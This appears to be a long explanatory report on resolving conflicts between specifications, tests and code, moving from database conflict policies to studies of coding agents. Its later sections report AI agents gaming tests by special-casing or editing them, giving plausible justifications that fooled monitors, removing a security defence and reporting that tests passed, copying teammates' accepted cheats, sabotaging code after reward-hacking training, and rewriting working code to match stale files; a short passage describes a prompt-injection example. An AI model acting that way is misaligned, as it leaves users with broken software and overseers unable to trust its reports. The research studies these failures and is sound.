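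Averaging the numbers gives 40, which nobody chose. Oracle suggests averages for scientific data such as temperatures, where each measurement may be slightly off and the truth probably lies nearby, but a returns window isn't a measurement. As Bleiholder and Naumann point out, an average also has no source that anyone can check. An agent that picks 60 or 20 can at least show where the number came from.

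When two sites change the same bank balance, a database can add up the changes. If the balance starts at 1,000, and one site adds 750 while the other subtracts 50, the result is 1,700. Oracle calls this delta resolution. It works because each change is an amount to add to or subtract from a total. It wouldn't work for the managers' window, because their decision, if they made one, was to have a window of 20 days, and combining that with somebody else's change would give a number that neither side wanted.

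### Keeping both values

A database can also keep both values so that the conflict can be resolved elsewhere. Dynamo does this for shopping carts. The storage system treats a cart as bytes it can't interpret, so on its own it could only apply a simple rule such as "last write wins". The shopping cart program can interpret the cart and merge two versions into one. According to All Things Distributed, this merge never loses an item that a customer added, but deleted items can come back.

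Merging can help when two artifacts contain lists. If the shop's document lists five kinds of goods that customers can return and the code accepts a sixth, an agent could put all six in both. But if the managers had removed the sixth kind from the document on purpose, the merge would restore it. Databases avoid this with a tombstone, a marker showing that a record was deleted. Requirements documents seldom have tombstones, so an agent often can't tell whether a missing requirement was removed or never written, though the version history may show which.

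The two numbers for the returns window can't be merged like this, so keeping both means escalating the conflict to the product owner. Similarly, Oracle's database puts a conflict in an error queue if its rules can't settle it. A stored record can wait there with two values, but the shop's program has to accept or refuse each parcel, so customers get the 20 days in the code until the product owner decides.

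### Instructions attached to a change

In some replicated storage systems, each change can include a dependency check and a merge procedure for handling conflicts. The dependency check is a query on the current data, together with the answer the change relies on. The merge procedure is a short program that runs if the query returns a different answer.

Suppose an employee books a meeting room for 1:30 while her laptop is offline. Her booking includes a dependency check, which tests whether any other meeting overlaps with that hour. The system runs the check when the laptop reconnects. If somebody else has taken the room, the merge procedure tries 3:00 the same day and then 9:30 the next morning. If neither time is free, it logs the conflict for a person to settle.

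The author of a change can make the check as strict as the purpose requires. For example, someone transferring $100 from an account that holds $150 only needs the balance to be at least $100 when the transfer goes through. A rule that treated every change to the balance as a conflict would block safe transfers.

A dependency check could have caught the shop's problem in June. The developer's commit could have included a check that the requirements document also has 20 days, and an instruction to notify the product owner if it didn't. The check would have failed immediately, while the developer still remembered where the 20 came from and could have explained it in a sentence. An agent that finds the mismatch months later has to reconstruct that explanation.

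### Repairs and consistent answers

Another approach is to rely only on facts that don't depend on how the conflict is resolved. Bleiholder and Naumann call this "No gossiping". Database theorists call it consistent query answering and define it in terms of repairs.

Let *D* be the rows of a database that breaks some rule, and let Δ(*D*, *D′*) be the set of rows that are in *D* or *D′* but not in both. A database *D′* is a repair of *D* if it obeys the rule and makes no unnecessary changes. This means that no other rule-abiding database *D″* satisfies

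Δ(*D*, *D″*) ⊊ Δ(*D*, *D′*)

An answer is consistent if it is the same in every repair. Each repair is a form of least change, judged by which rows change rather than how many.

Suppose a database has one row for each of the shop's four records of the returns window, plus a row for a 14-day exchange window that nobody disputes. The rule is that all rows on the same subject must have the same number. There are two repairs, deleting the two rows with 20 or deleting the two rows with 60. Deleting all four would also satisfy the rule, but it isn't a repair, because it deletes everything that either repair deletes and more.

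With extra copies, there are still the same two repairs, and neither gains weight. If twenty more help pages had the number 20, deleting them all along with the constant's row would still be a repair, because any page left would conflict with the 60.

| Question | Repair with 60 | Repair with 20 | Consistent answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How long is the exchange window? | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days |
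| How long is the returns window? | 60 days | 20 days | None |
| Does the shop accept a return on day 15? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it accept a return on day 45? | Yes | No | None |
| Does it accept a return on day 70? | No | No | No |

Only days 21 to 60 are in dispute, so an agent can write tests for day 15 and day 70 while the product owner decides about the disputed days. But the method assumes that one of the recorded numbers is right. If both are wrong and the product owner meant 10 days, the shop shouldn't accept a return on day 15.

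Someone who knows that one row is more trustworthy than another can add this as a preference. A repair is then preferred if nobody can improve it by replacing a row with a conflicting row that ranks higher. If the document ranks above the constant, only the repair with 60 is preferred, and the returns window has a consistent answer again. If newer rows rank above older ones, the answer is 20.

Preferences don't have to cover every pair of records. Suppose an old email gives the window as 30 days, and the product owner confirms that the document replaced it. Nobody has ranked the document against the constant. The email's 30 is eliminated because replacing it with the document's 60 is an improvement, but the 60 and the constant's 20 both remain, so the agent can leave the email out of its question to the product owner. Preferences also can't be circular. A shop that ranks the document above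 the code because it is official, and the code above the document because it is newer, has to decide which reason matters more.

### The policies applied to the shop

The table shows the result of each policy for the returns window and what would have to be true for it to be right.

| Policy | Result | What would make it right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Latest change | 20 | Somebody meant the June change to replace the March decision |
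| Document takes priority | 60 | Nobody with authority has changed the policy since March |
| Majority of artifacts | Tie | The artifacts are independent, which they aren't |
| Average | 40 | The numbers are inexact measurements of the same thing, which they aren't |
| Keep both | Escalate | Somebody can answer in time |
| Consistent answers | Accept up to day 20, refuse after day 60 | One of the two numbers is correct |

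Recency and document priority are the only policies in the table that pick one of the recorded numbers, and they pick different ones. Using either one means guessing what happened in June.

### Where the comparison with replicas fails

Bleiholder and Naumann define a contradiction as two or more different values for the same property of the same object. In their example, one database dates the film *Snatch* to 2000 and another to 1999. A film has only one production year, so at least one database is wrong.

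The shop's two numbers may describe different properties. They have different directions of fit, since the 60 is how long the shop should accept returns and the 20 is how long its software does. Both are accurate if, for example, a developer mistyped the constant. Under a policy that treats the numbers as conflicting reports of one fact, one of them must be false, but there may be no false report to find.

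This matters most for rules that prefer the latest change. When a customer moves house, her old address stops being true, so a newer address should normally replace an older one. But a change to the code doesn't make an earlier requirement out of date. If agents edit the code all day and the product owner edits the specification twice a year, the code will nearly always be newer, so "latest change wins" will in practice mean keeping the code and changing the specification.

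The comparison with databases works better when both artifacts record decisions. If the managers chose 20 days and only the constant records that choice, the document contains an older decision about the same policy and the constant a newer one, so recency is a sensible rule. Two requirements from different departments also record decisions, and ranking the departments may settle a conflict between them. An agent therefore has to work out what kind of record each number is before it can borrow a rule from databases, and that is much of what it needs to know to decide which one to change.

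### What a mistake costs

A fixed policy also doesn't account for how much harm a wrong choice would do. Dynamo's users seem to have considered this when they chose their policies. The service that stores customers' session information uses "last write wins", while the shopping cart service merges versions, presumably because a lost cart item can mean a lost sale.

An agent can weigh costs explicitly. In the following example all the numbers are invented. Let *p* be the probability that the code is wrong. Assume for now that either the code or the specification is wrong but not both, that a correct edit costs nothing, and that the product owner will give the right answer if asked. A mistaken change to the code costs 10. A mistaken change to the specification costs 100, because it destroys the record that would have revealed the mistake, and people will write later code and tests from it.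 Asking costs 2. The expected costs are:

- **Change the code:** 10 × (1 − *p*), because this is a mistake if the code was right.
- **Change the specification:** 100 × *p*, because this is a mistake if the code was wrong.
- **Ask:** 2, whatever *p* is.

Changing the code is better than asking when 10 × (1 − *p*) is less than 2, which means *p* is above 0.8. Changing the specification is better than asking when 100 × *p* is less than 2, which means *p* is below 0.02.

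| Probability that the code is wrong | Change the code | Change the specification | Ask | Cheapest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 9.9 | 1 | 2 | Change the specification |
| 0.10 | 9 | 10 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.60 | 4 | 60 | 2 | Ask |
| 0.90 | 1 | 90 | 2 | Change the code |

At 0.60 the code is more likely to be wrong than the specification, and changing the code is the better of the two edits, but asking is still better than either. At 0.10 the specification is probably wrong, yet changing it would be the worst of the three options.

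The loss from asking may be greater at some times, such as at night. If that loss is *a*, changing the code is better than asking when *p* is above 1 − *a*/10, and changing the specification is better than asking when *p* is below *a*/100.

| Cost of asking | Change the code if *p* is above | Change the specification if *p* is below | Range in which to ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.90 |
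| 2 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 to 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | None |

As the loss from asking rises, the agent should guess more often, and nearly all of the extra guesses should be changes to the code. Once that loss exceeds about 9.1, the agent should never ask. It should change the specification if *p* is below 1/11 (about 0.09), where the two edits have the same expected loss, and change the code otherwise.

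Looking for evidence can change *p*, but not always by enough to matter. Suppose the agent starts at 0.5 and searches old messages for a decision by the managers. If they did shorten the window, there is a 60% chance that it will find a message that seems to confirm this. If the 20 was a slip, there is still a 5% chance that it will find something misleading. By Bayes' rule, finding a message lowers *p* to

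(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.077

and finding nothing raises it to

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.40) ≈ 0.70

If asking carries a penalty of 2, the agent should ask in both cases, although a message would help the product owner answer. If the penalty is 8, the agent should change the specification when it finds a message and the code when it doesn't.

The thresholds also depend on how harmful each mistake is assumed to be. If the constant may be the only trace of the managers' decision, overwriting it could be as harmful as overwriting the specification. With a penalty of 100 for either mistake and 2 for asking, the agent should change the code only if *p* is above 0.98.

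If both numbers could be wrong, the threshold for changing the code applies to the probability that the specification is right, which is lower than the probability that the code is wrong. Suppose there is a 75% chance that the window should be 60, as specified, a 10% chance that it should be 20, as coded, and a 15% chance that it should be something else. The code is wrong with probability 0.90, but the specification is right with probability 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.80. Changing the code to 60 would be a mistake 25% of the time, for an expected loss of 2.5, so asking has a lower expected loss.

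Finally, the agent's estimate of *p* may be poor. Under the threshold, it changes the specification only when it is more than 98% sure that the code is right. An agent that is this sure but right only 90% of the time would lose an average of 10 per edit, five times what it would lose by asking.

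## What coding agents do when tests contradict the task description

A coding agent's training may not penalize mistaken edits, although the cost calculation for the shop counted each one as a loss. Developers train many agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the agent's attempts at a task and adjusts the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score often depends on whether the tests pass, and Ghosh (2026) points out in *Truthgate* that the score often depends on files the agent controls.

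Suppose a training program gives 1 point if the shop's test passes and 0 if it fails, and the agent may edit every file.

| Response | Test afterwards | Score if the 20 was a slip | Score if the managers chose 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set the constant to 60 | Passes | 1 | 1 |
| Set the test to 20 | Passes | 1 | 1 |
| Leave both and ask the product owner | Fails | 0 | 0 |

The agent gets the same scores whichever June history is true, so this training gives it no reason to find out which one is. Asking doesn't raise its score, although asking was often the best choice when mistakes had bad consequences.

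Both edits earn the same score, so an agent may come to favour the easier one. In the shop example they are equally easy, since each changes one number. But suppose the fault is deep in a large program, and within its allotted steps the agent succeeds in repairing the code 60% of the time and in editing the test 99% of the time. Over many attempts, editing the test earns more points, so training makes it more common. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that the people who set the score didn't intend. This is only a tendency, because developers can also train agents against it, for example by penalising edits to tests.

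### Tasks that an honest agent must fail

On a normal task, a passing test doesn't reveal how the agent made it pass. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got round this by building tasks on which an honest agent has to fail. They used 103 hard programming puzzles from a benchmark called LiveCodeBench, along with bug reports from SWE-bench. A language model then altered the tests in one of two ways:

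- In a one-off task, it changed the expected result of a single test. If the shop's document allows returns for 60 days, a test that used to expect the shop to accept a return on day 45 might now expect a refusal.
- In a conflicting task, it copied a test and gave the copy a different expected result. One test would expect the shop to accept a return on day 45, and another would expect it to refuse the same return.

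A program that follows the description fails the one-off test. In a conflicting task, the tests also contradict each other, so passing them all would require two different outputs for the same input. Zhong and colleagues therefore count every pass as cheating. For the SWE-bench tasks, they kept an altered test only if both the original developers' fix and the unrepaired code failed it, which left 349 tasks of each kind.

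The agents could read and edit the tests but were told not to edit them. They could submit up to ten times and received feedback about the tests after each failed submission. The table shows how often three models from 2025 passed the SWE-bench tasks.

| Model | One-off tasks | Conflicting tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 54% | 50% |
| o3 | 39% | 49% |

GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench puzzles, where it had no tools and submitted a single function. Zhong and colleagues found that giving agents more tools generally led to more cheating.

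Counting every pass as a violation of the description is slightly too strict, because an altered test may concern behaviour the description never specified. In Biyani and Dvijotham's SpecGuard experiment, 51 of the 349 altered tests did. But this can't explain much of GPT-5's 76%. If the one-off tasks had the same share of such tests and GPT-5 passed all of them, it would still have passed about 72% of the rest.

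### The shortcuts

Zhong and colleagues sorted the cheating into four kinds. Some agents edited the tests. Others special-cased the code, so that it returned the required answer for the exact input in the test and behaved normally otherwise. In the shop example, such a program would refuse returns on day 45 but accept them on days 44 and 46. The third kind was changing how the program compares values, so that a comparison succeeds whatever the answer is. The fourth was keeping a record of earlier calls, so that the program could return a different result for the same input the second time.

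On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing tests made up more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four shortcuts. On the one-off tasks, OpenAI's models mostly special-cased the code. So agents from different developers chose opposite files to change, and neither change was a real repair.

Some agents also gave reasons for following the test that sounded legitimate. One Django task was to make a database connection stop using two outdated option names. The altered test required the program to prefer an outdated name when both the old and new names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did so and justified it as "backward compatibility". A second model checking the work for cheating accepted the explanation. Such monitors caught 86 to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42 to 65% on SWE-bench.

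### Prompts, test access and a way to stop

Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. All four forbade editing the tests.

| Prompt | What else it told the agent |
| --- | --- |
| A | Follow the specification and pass all the tests |
| B | Follow the specification |
| C | Follow the specification, look for faulty tests and explain what is wrong with them; a correct program matters more than passing them |
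| D | Follow the specification, look for faulty tests, and on finding one, stop and explain it instead of bending the code to pass |

With prompts A and B, GPT-5 and o3 both cheated in more than 85% of tasks. Prompt D reduced GPT-5's cheating rate from a high of 92% to 1%, and o3's to 33%. The prompts made no statistically significant difference to the models' performance on the unaltered puzzles.

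Prompt wording mattered less on SWE-bench. The rates in the earlier table come from a strict prompt adapted from D. A looser prompt similar to B raised GPT-5's rate on the conflicting tasks from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.

Restricting access to the tests also reduced cheating. When agents couldn't see the tests, they almost never passed the altered ones, but they also did worse on the original tasks. Most of the remaining passes probably weren't deliberate cheating, because they seemed to come from programs general enough to accommodate an unexpected test. Letting agents read the tests but not change them avoided most of the drop in performance on the original tasks. This worked well on Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by editing tests, but it couldn't stop agents from special-casing the tests.

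One change let an agent that found an error in the task submit a phrase asking for human intervention, which ended the run. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Performance on the original tasks fell only a little.

The strict prompt had already told agents to stop when they found a faulty test. But in the main experiment, stopping didn't end the run, and agents that failed the tests were repeatedly told they had failed and had to continue. The main rates therefore partly reflect how agents behave when no honest action is accepted. Allowing several submissions raised average cheating on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38% and honest success on the original benchmark from 80% to 83%.

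### Rates in 2026

By late 2026, the differences between models had become very large. For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small tasks, each with a specification and five tests, one of which was wrong. In one task, a function was supposed to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent's instructions forbade editing the tests. Each model worked on every task six times under different conditions, such as criticism for earlier failures or a notice that an auditor would review its changes.

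Ghosh ran three Claude models on the LiveCodeBench tasks from ImpossibleBench. Biyani and Dvijotham also report a rate for GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-bench, but they don't specify the prompt, the type of altered test, or what access the agent had to the tests.

| Work | Model | Cheating rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ozer and Nti, small tasks | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |
| | Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
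| | Kimi K3 | 69% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| Ghosh, one-off LiveCodeBench tasks | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% |
| | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5.6% |
| | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Biyani and Dvijotham, SWE-bench | GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% |

The 81% figure suggests that the problem on SWE-bench persisted. It doesn't show that OpenAI's models got worse after GPT-5's 76%, because the conditions may have been different.

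Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated in none of its 120 runs on the small tasks but in 39 of 90 on the LiveCodeBench ones, so a rate of zero on one set of tasks doesn't mean that a model never cheats. One possible reason for the difference is that a wrong palindrome test is easy to recognize, whereas an agent working on a hard puzzle may be less sure whether the test or its own reading of the task is wrong. The instructions also differed between the two sets.

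At least in these experiments, editing the tests has become less common than changing the code to fit them. In Ghosh's main study, the Claude models cheated only by special-casing. In Ozer and Nti's study, only Qwen and DeepSeek edited tests, in 27 of their 161 cheating runs. Protecting the test files would therefore have prevented little of the cheating.

Changing code to satisfy an incorrect test can do more harm than the incorrect test itself. Biyani and Dvijotham describe an agent that was told to preserve a defence against attackers taking over a user's session. A test had been altered so that it could pass only without the defence, so the agent removed the defence and reported that all tests passed.

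Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published report on testing the model, also covers this behaviour. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, gives a hacking rate on impossible coding problems of 37.5% for Mythos Preview and 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6. A prompt discouraging hacking reduced the rates to 20.0% and 37.5%, respectively. On impossible tasks that involved operating a graphical interface, the same kind of prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often with it (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

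Two other benchmarks test for reward hacking on tasks that an agent can complete honestly. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave agents LiveCodeBench problems in a setting where they could easily edit the tests or hard-code the expected answers. It checked for hacking with hidden tests, language-model judges and detection of changes to the test files. It found explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. The judges worked very well in clear cases, and the hidden tests did little to improve detection.

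*SpecBench* (2026) asks agents to build whole systems of 1,500 to 110,000 lines and compares their results on visible and hidden tests. A gap between the two means that the agent has passed the visible tests without building what they were meant to check. *SpecBench* attributes this gap to architectural failures, such as features built in isolation from one another, and not to tampering with tests. Its results therefore concern a broader problem than whether to edit the test or the code.

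### Whether "cheating" is a fair word

Ozer and Nti instructed their agents to implement each function according to its specification and told them that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. They didn't tell the agents which took priority if the two conflicted. A human developer would have to guess, and one who followed the test wouldn't necessarily be dishonest. In one run, DeepSeek's reasoning included the sentence "The tests are the source of truth since I can't modify them."

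Ozer and Nti ran all seven models again, this time telling the agent that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, that it should leave the test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting a conflict was an acceptable outcome. No model cheated in these 280 runs, and the agent reported the conflict in 279 of them. In the matching runs without these instructions, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time.

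So these models could resolve the conflict honestly, and much of the original difference between them came from which instruction they prioritized when nobody had ranked the two. A developer who wants the specification to take priority should say so. If the specification turns out to be wrong, this rule does little harm, because the agent leaves the test alone and a person learns about the disagreement.

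But the new instruction did three things at once: it ranked the specification above the tests, forbade bending the code to fit the tests, and gave the agent an acceptable way to finish. Ghosh's results suggest that the ban alone can account for much of the effect. One sentence telling Claude Sonnet 5.5 not to special-case tests reduced its cheating from 22 of 60 tasks to 1.

The comparison between ImpossibleBench's prompts is less favourable to the agents. GPT-5 and o3 cheated about as often with prompt B, which doesn't ask them to pass the tests, as with prompt A, which does. But the repeated messages about failing tests may still have implied that the agents should make them pass. The strict SWE-bench prompt has a similar weakness, because it includes the tip "Look at the failing tests to understand what behavior is expected", which an agent could take as a reason to trust the test.

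The conflicting tasks contain two tests that require opposite answers to the same question, so even an agent that sincerely believes tests outrank the specification can't follow both. To pass, it has to use a shortcut, such as editing a test, rigging the comparison or making the program answer differently the second time. GPT-5's 54% on these tasks is therefore better evidence of cheating than its 76% on the one-off tasks, where some agents may have trusted the test over the specification.

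Special-casing is also an odd way to resolve the conflict in the test's favor. If the shop wanted to refuse returns on day 45, it would presumably want to refuse them on day 46 too. A program that refuses them only on day 45 doesn't follow the document or any policy the test could reasonably be meant to check.

Ozer and Nti had two language models examine all 467 cheating runs. The agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning in 97% of these runs, and in 35% it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. But only 30% of the reports to the user explained the conflict clearly. Kimi K3 explained it in 70 of its 83 cheating runs and asked the team to correct the test, which looks more like a bad guess about which instruction should take priority than an attempt to deceive. Gemini 3.6 Flash never explained it clearly in 120 runs.

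Agents may sometimes fail to mention a special case without meaning to hide it. In Ghosh's main study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 never mentioned their special cases while working, but they mostly wrote no visible text. When Ghosh asked for a final report, they disclosed the special case in all 55 reports on cheating runs. A developer who never asks for a report, or who reads only the test results, would still be misled.

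It therefore seems fair to use the word "cheating" for most passes on tasks where the tests contradict the description, and for cases where an agent knowingly writes code to special-case a test and hides it. The word is less fair when the instructions don't say whether the test or the description takes priority, and the agent follows the test and openly says so.

### How well the incentive argument holds up

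*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested how agents respond when they learn what counts as success. The agents, mostly running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, worked on LiveCodeBench tasks from ImpossibleBench. Their instructions forbade special-casing and told them to write "ABORT" and explain why if they couldn't complete the task as specified. Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. When Vaid added a sentence saying that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in a team, without that sentence and with no earlier work to look at, cheated in 4 of 68.

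This supports the first part of the incentive argument. Telling an agent how its work would be judged was enough to make it break a clear rule, even though it received no training during the experiment. The result also shows the limits of a ban, since the agent mostly obeyed it until the prompt gave it a competing standard of success.

The second part, that agents prefer the repair that takes less work, has much weaker support. Zhong and colleagues found that agents cheated more on the altered versions of easier SWE-bench tasks, although such a preference might be expected to cause more cheating on hard tasks, where an honest solution takes more work. This finding doesn't refute the argument, because no amount of honest work could pass these tests, and an agent may need to understand a complicated program before it can cheat effectively.

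Agents sometimes cheat before they have run any tests. In Ghosh's study, the agent's first version of the code already contained a special case in 16 of the 55 cheating runs. The number of earlier failed test runs predicted cheating no better than chance. However, Ozer and Nti found that criticism for repeated failure raised cheating from 68% to 86% among the three models in their main study that cheated at all, though they hadn't planned this comparison in advance. A threat to shut the model down made no difference.

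A direct test would need tasks that an agent can complete honestly, where either the test or the code is at fault and the amount of work needed to change each is known. The impossible tasks don't meet these conditions, because one of the two repairs doesn't exist. They do show that an agent can resist the incentive. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in all of Vaid's runs, and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheating had been accepted.

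### Whether cheating spreads

Most agents in Vaid's experiments were more easily influenced. In teams of GPT-5.6 Luna agents, a shared file showed each teammate's submitted code and whether the automated check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheat didn't fully undo its influence. When an AI reviewer judged the submissions, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

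A project's version history is a similar shared record. If an earlier agent changed the shop's code to satisfy a faulty test and a developer accepted the change, the next agent may treat it as an example to follow. Warnings helped most when they came early. After a teammate warned in the team chat about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabelled cheat, but 82% copied one that the record had labelled as accepted.

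The influence of an accepted cheat can also carry over to a new task. Among agents that had seen one, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that hadn't. Seeing the cheat hadn't changed the models themselves, so the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%) when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

Training can have a more lasting effect. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The tasks came from Anthropic's real training and were chosen because they were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways the training hadn't rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims, and tried to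 sabotage code, including code for the researchers' own project.

Further safety training on ordinary conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but the misbehaviour persisted when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating worked better, as did more varied safety training and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. With that last change, the model still learned to cheat, but the other misbehaviour largely didn't follow.

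That result makes the argument over the word "cheating" matter in practice, because what a model learns from altering code to fit a test seems to depend partly on whether its instructions present this as a violation. Training tasks that forbid shortcuts but reward them may be especially harmful, because they reward the model for breaking a rule. The experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training has such effects, since the researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and chose tasks where cheating would be rewarded.

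## What coding agents do when instruction files or users' edits contradict the code

Many projects contain an instruction file that coding agents read before starting any task. Anthropic's Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md, and OpenAI's Codex CLI reads AGENTS.md. Developers use these files to record how to build the project and which coding conventions it follows. In recent experiments, agents that found a contradiction between such a file and the code usually followed the file, even when the file was out of date.

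Instruction files go out of date easily. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a study of 441 company repositories in which developers never changed 73.8% of these files after first committing them. They also cite a study of 356 public repositories, 23.0% of which had instruction files that referred to code that no longer existed. Instruction files also go out of date in busy projects. After the software company Supabase moved its dashboard to version 19 of React, a library for building web pages, one of its agent files listed version 18 for another 13 days.

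### Following a stale file

Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects, each with working code, passing tests, an instruction file and a request for a new feature. The code in each project consistently used one convention, and the instruction file specified another. For example, the code might record its progress with Python's logging system while the file specified "print", the basic command for displaying text. Each feature required four or five such choices, drawn from 16 kinds that included how to store amounts of money and how to signal errors. The requests didn't mention conventions. For each kind of choice, the code's convention and the file's were swapped in some projects, so an agent's general preference for, say, logging over print couldn't explain the results.

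Claude Code ran with Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Codex CLI ran with GPT-6 Sol. Each agent worked on every project four times, twice with the files unchanged and twice with an added sentence that gave the code precedence, for a total of 320 runs.

Without the sentence, 90.1% of the agents' choices followed the stale file, 4.2% followed the code, and the rest matched neither. Both agents usually followed the file in 14 of the 16 kinds of choice. The exceptions were money and configuration, where Claude Code followed it less than half the time. Perhaps these conflicts are harder to overlook because new code has to exchange values with old code. If the existing code stores a price as 1999 pence and a new feature stores it as 19.99, the shop may charge 20p for a £19.99 shirt.

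Claude Code reported a conflict between the instruction file and the code in 79 of its 80 runs, but 86.2% of its choices in those runs still followed the file. In one report, it described the existing modules as going "against CLAUDE.md", treating the code as wrong without any evidence of whether the code or the file was current.

Codex CLI mentioned a conflict in only two of its 80 replies. In 20 runs it also rewrote existing code to match the instruction file, removing a median of 198 lines from nine files. Xu and Wu restored the project's original tests so that the agent couldn't pass by rewriting them too, and the tests failed in 17 of the 20 runs. In one project, the agent had replaced a named list of values with plain text constants, as the instruction file asked, and the tests could no longer find the list.

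A failed test in these runs shows that the agent removed something the tests relied on. The removal was damage because the code was up to date. If the team had wanted the convention in the instruction file, someone would have had to change both the code and those tests.

### A sentence that gives the code precedence

The added sentence told agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" whenever documentation and code disagreed, and to report each inconsistency. Xu and Wu put it in the user's instruction file, which applies to all their projects, so nobody had to find the stale lines first. The table shows its effect across 80 runs per agent in each condition.

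| Result | Claude Code, without | Claude Code, with | Codex CLI, without | Codex CLI, with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choices that followed the code | 7.5% | 94.4% | 0.8% | 88.3% |
| Runs that reported a conflict | 79 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Runs that rewrote existing code | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Runs that passed all tests | 80 | 80 | 63 | 80 |

Across both agents, 91.4% of choices now followed the code. A short instruction about the conflict changed most of the outcomes, as did the ImpossibleBench prompt that told agents to stop at a faulty test.

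Xu and Wu didn't test the sentence's precedence rule separately from its request to report conflicts. Claude Code was already reporting conflicts, so the precedence rule probably accounts for most of its change. Codex CLI had rarely reported them, and the request may have made it compare the file with the code more carefully.

### Why the file might win

Xu and Wu attribute the agents' behaviour to how the file and the code reach the model. Claude Code puts the instruction file in a user message, prefaced by an instruction that the model "MUST follow them exactly as written". Codex CLI also puts the file in a user message, but without the emphasis. The model sees the code only when the agent opens a file, and receives it as tool output. Developers train models to prioritise users' instructions over text from tools.

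This ranking protects users against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read. Suppose the shop's agent looks up delivery prices on a courier's web page that contains hidden instructions for AI tools to set the returns window to 365 days. An agent that obeyed everything it read would make the change, and anyone who could edit a web page or file it read could control it. OpenAI reports that models trained to rank instructions by how trustworthy the source is resist such attacks better.

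OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, contains the ranking that Xu and Wu describe. The Spec's fixed rules come first, then instructions from OpenAI's system messages, then the developer's, then the user's. Tool output has no authority by default, and models should treat any instructions in it as information. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* on the revisions of December 2025 and August 2026 mention no change to this. The latest revision reorganised the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. The notice of that revision, dated 29 October 2026, in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of OpenAI's announcements, mentions no such change either.

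But the 2025 Spec doesn't ask models to prefer a stale line to current code. OpenAI says the ranking decides which instructions apply, and a module that uses logging is information about the project rather than an instruction. A model can use that information to work out what the user wants. The Spec also makes an exception for instructions that the model suspects are mistaken. If every module in a project contradicts a line in the instruction file, the model has good reason to suspect that the line is mistaken.

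The Spec also treats a user who asks for a new feature as implicitly delegating authority to the project's AGENTS and README files and to relevant code comments, even if these arrive as tool output. If such an instruction could cause serious side effects, the model should ask first. When it is unsure about something less serious, it should make its best guess and clearly state its assumption. Claude Code did roughly this when it followed the file and reported the conflict, although the Spec doesn't apply to Anthropic's models. Codex CLI, which runs on an OpenAI model, usually guessed without mentioning the conflict.

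If the ranking is the cause, the models seem to have learned a cruder version than OpenAI wrote. They may favour anything that arrives as an instruction over anything that arrives from a tool, even when the tool output is only evidence.

### What the experiment shows about the cause

Xu and Wu changed which side had precedence, but not how the file or the code reached the model. Their explanation predicts that the added sentence will work, because it also arrives as an instruction. Other explanations predict the same result. For example, if agents follow explicit statements over patterns they have to infer from code, wherever those statements appear, they would follow both the stale line and the added sentence, which is explicit and addresses the conflict directly.

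A more direct test would put the same stale line in an ordinary document that the agent opens with a tool. If agents followed the line much less often there, how it reaches them would matter. If they followed it just as often, its wording would more likely be the cause. A second version could paste the existing code into the user's message to see whether agents then gave it more weight.

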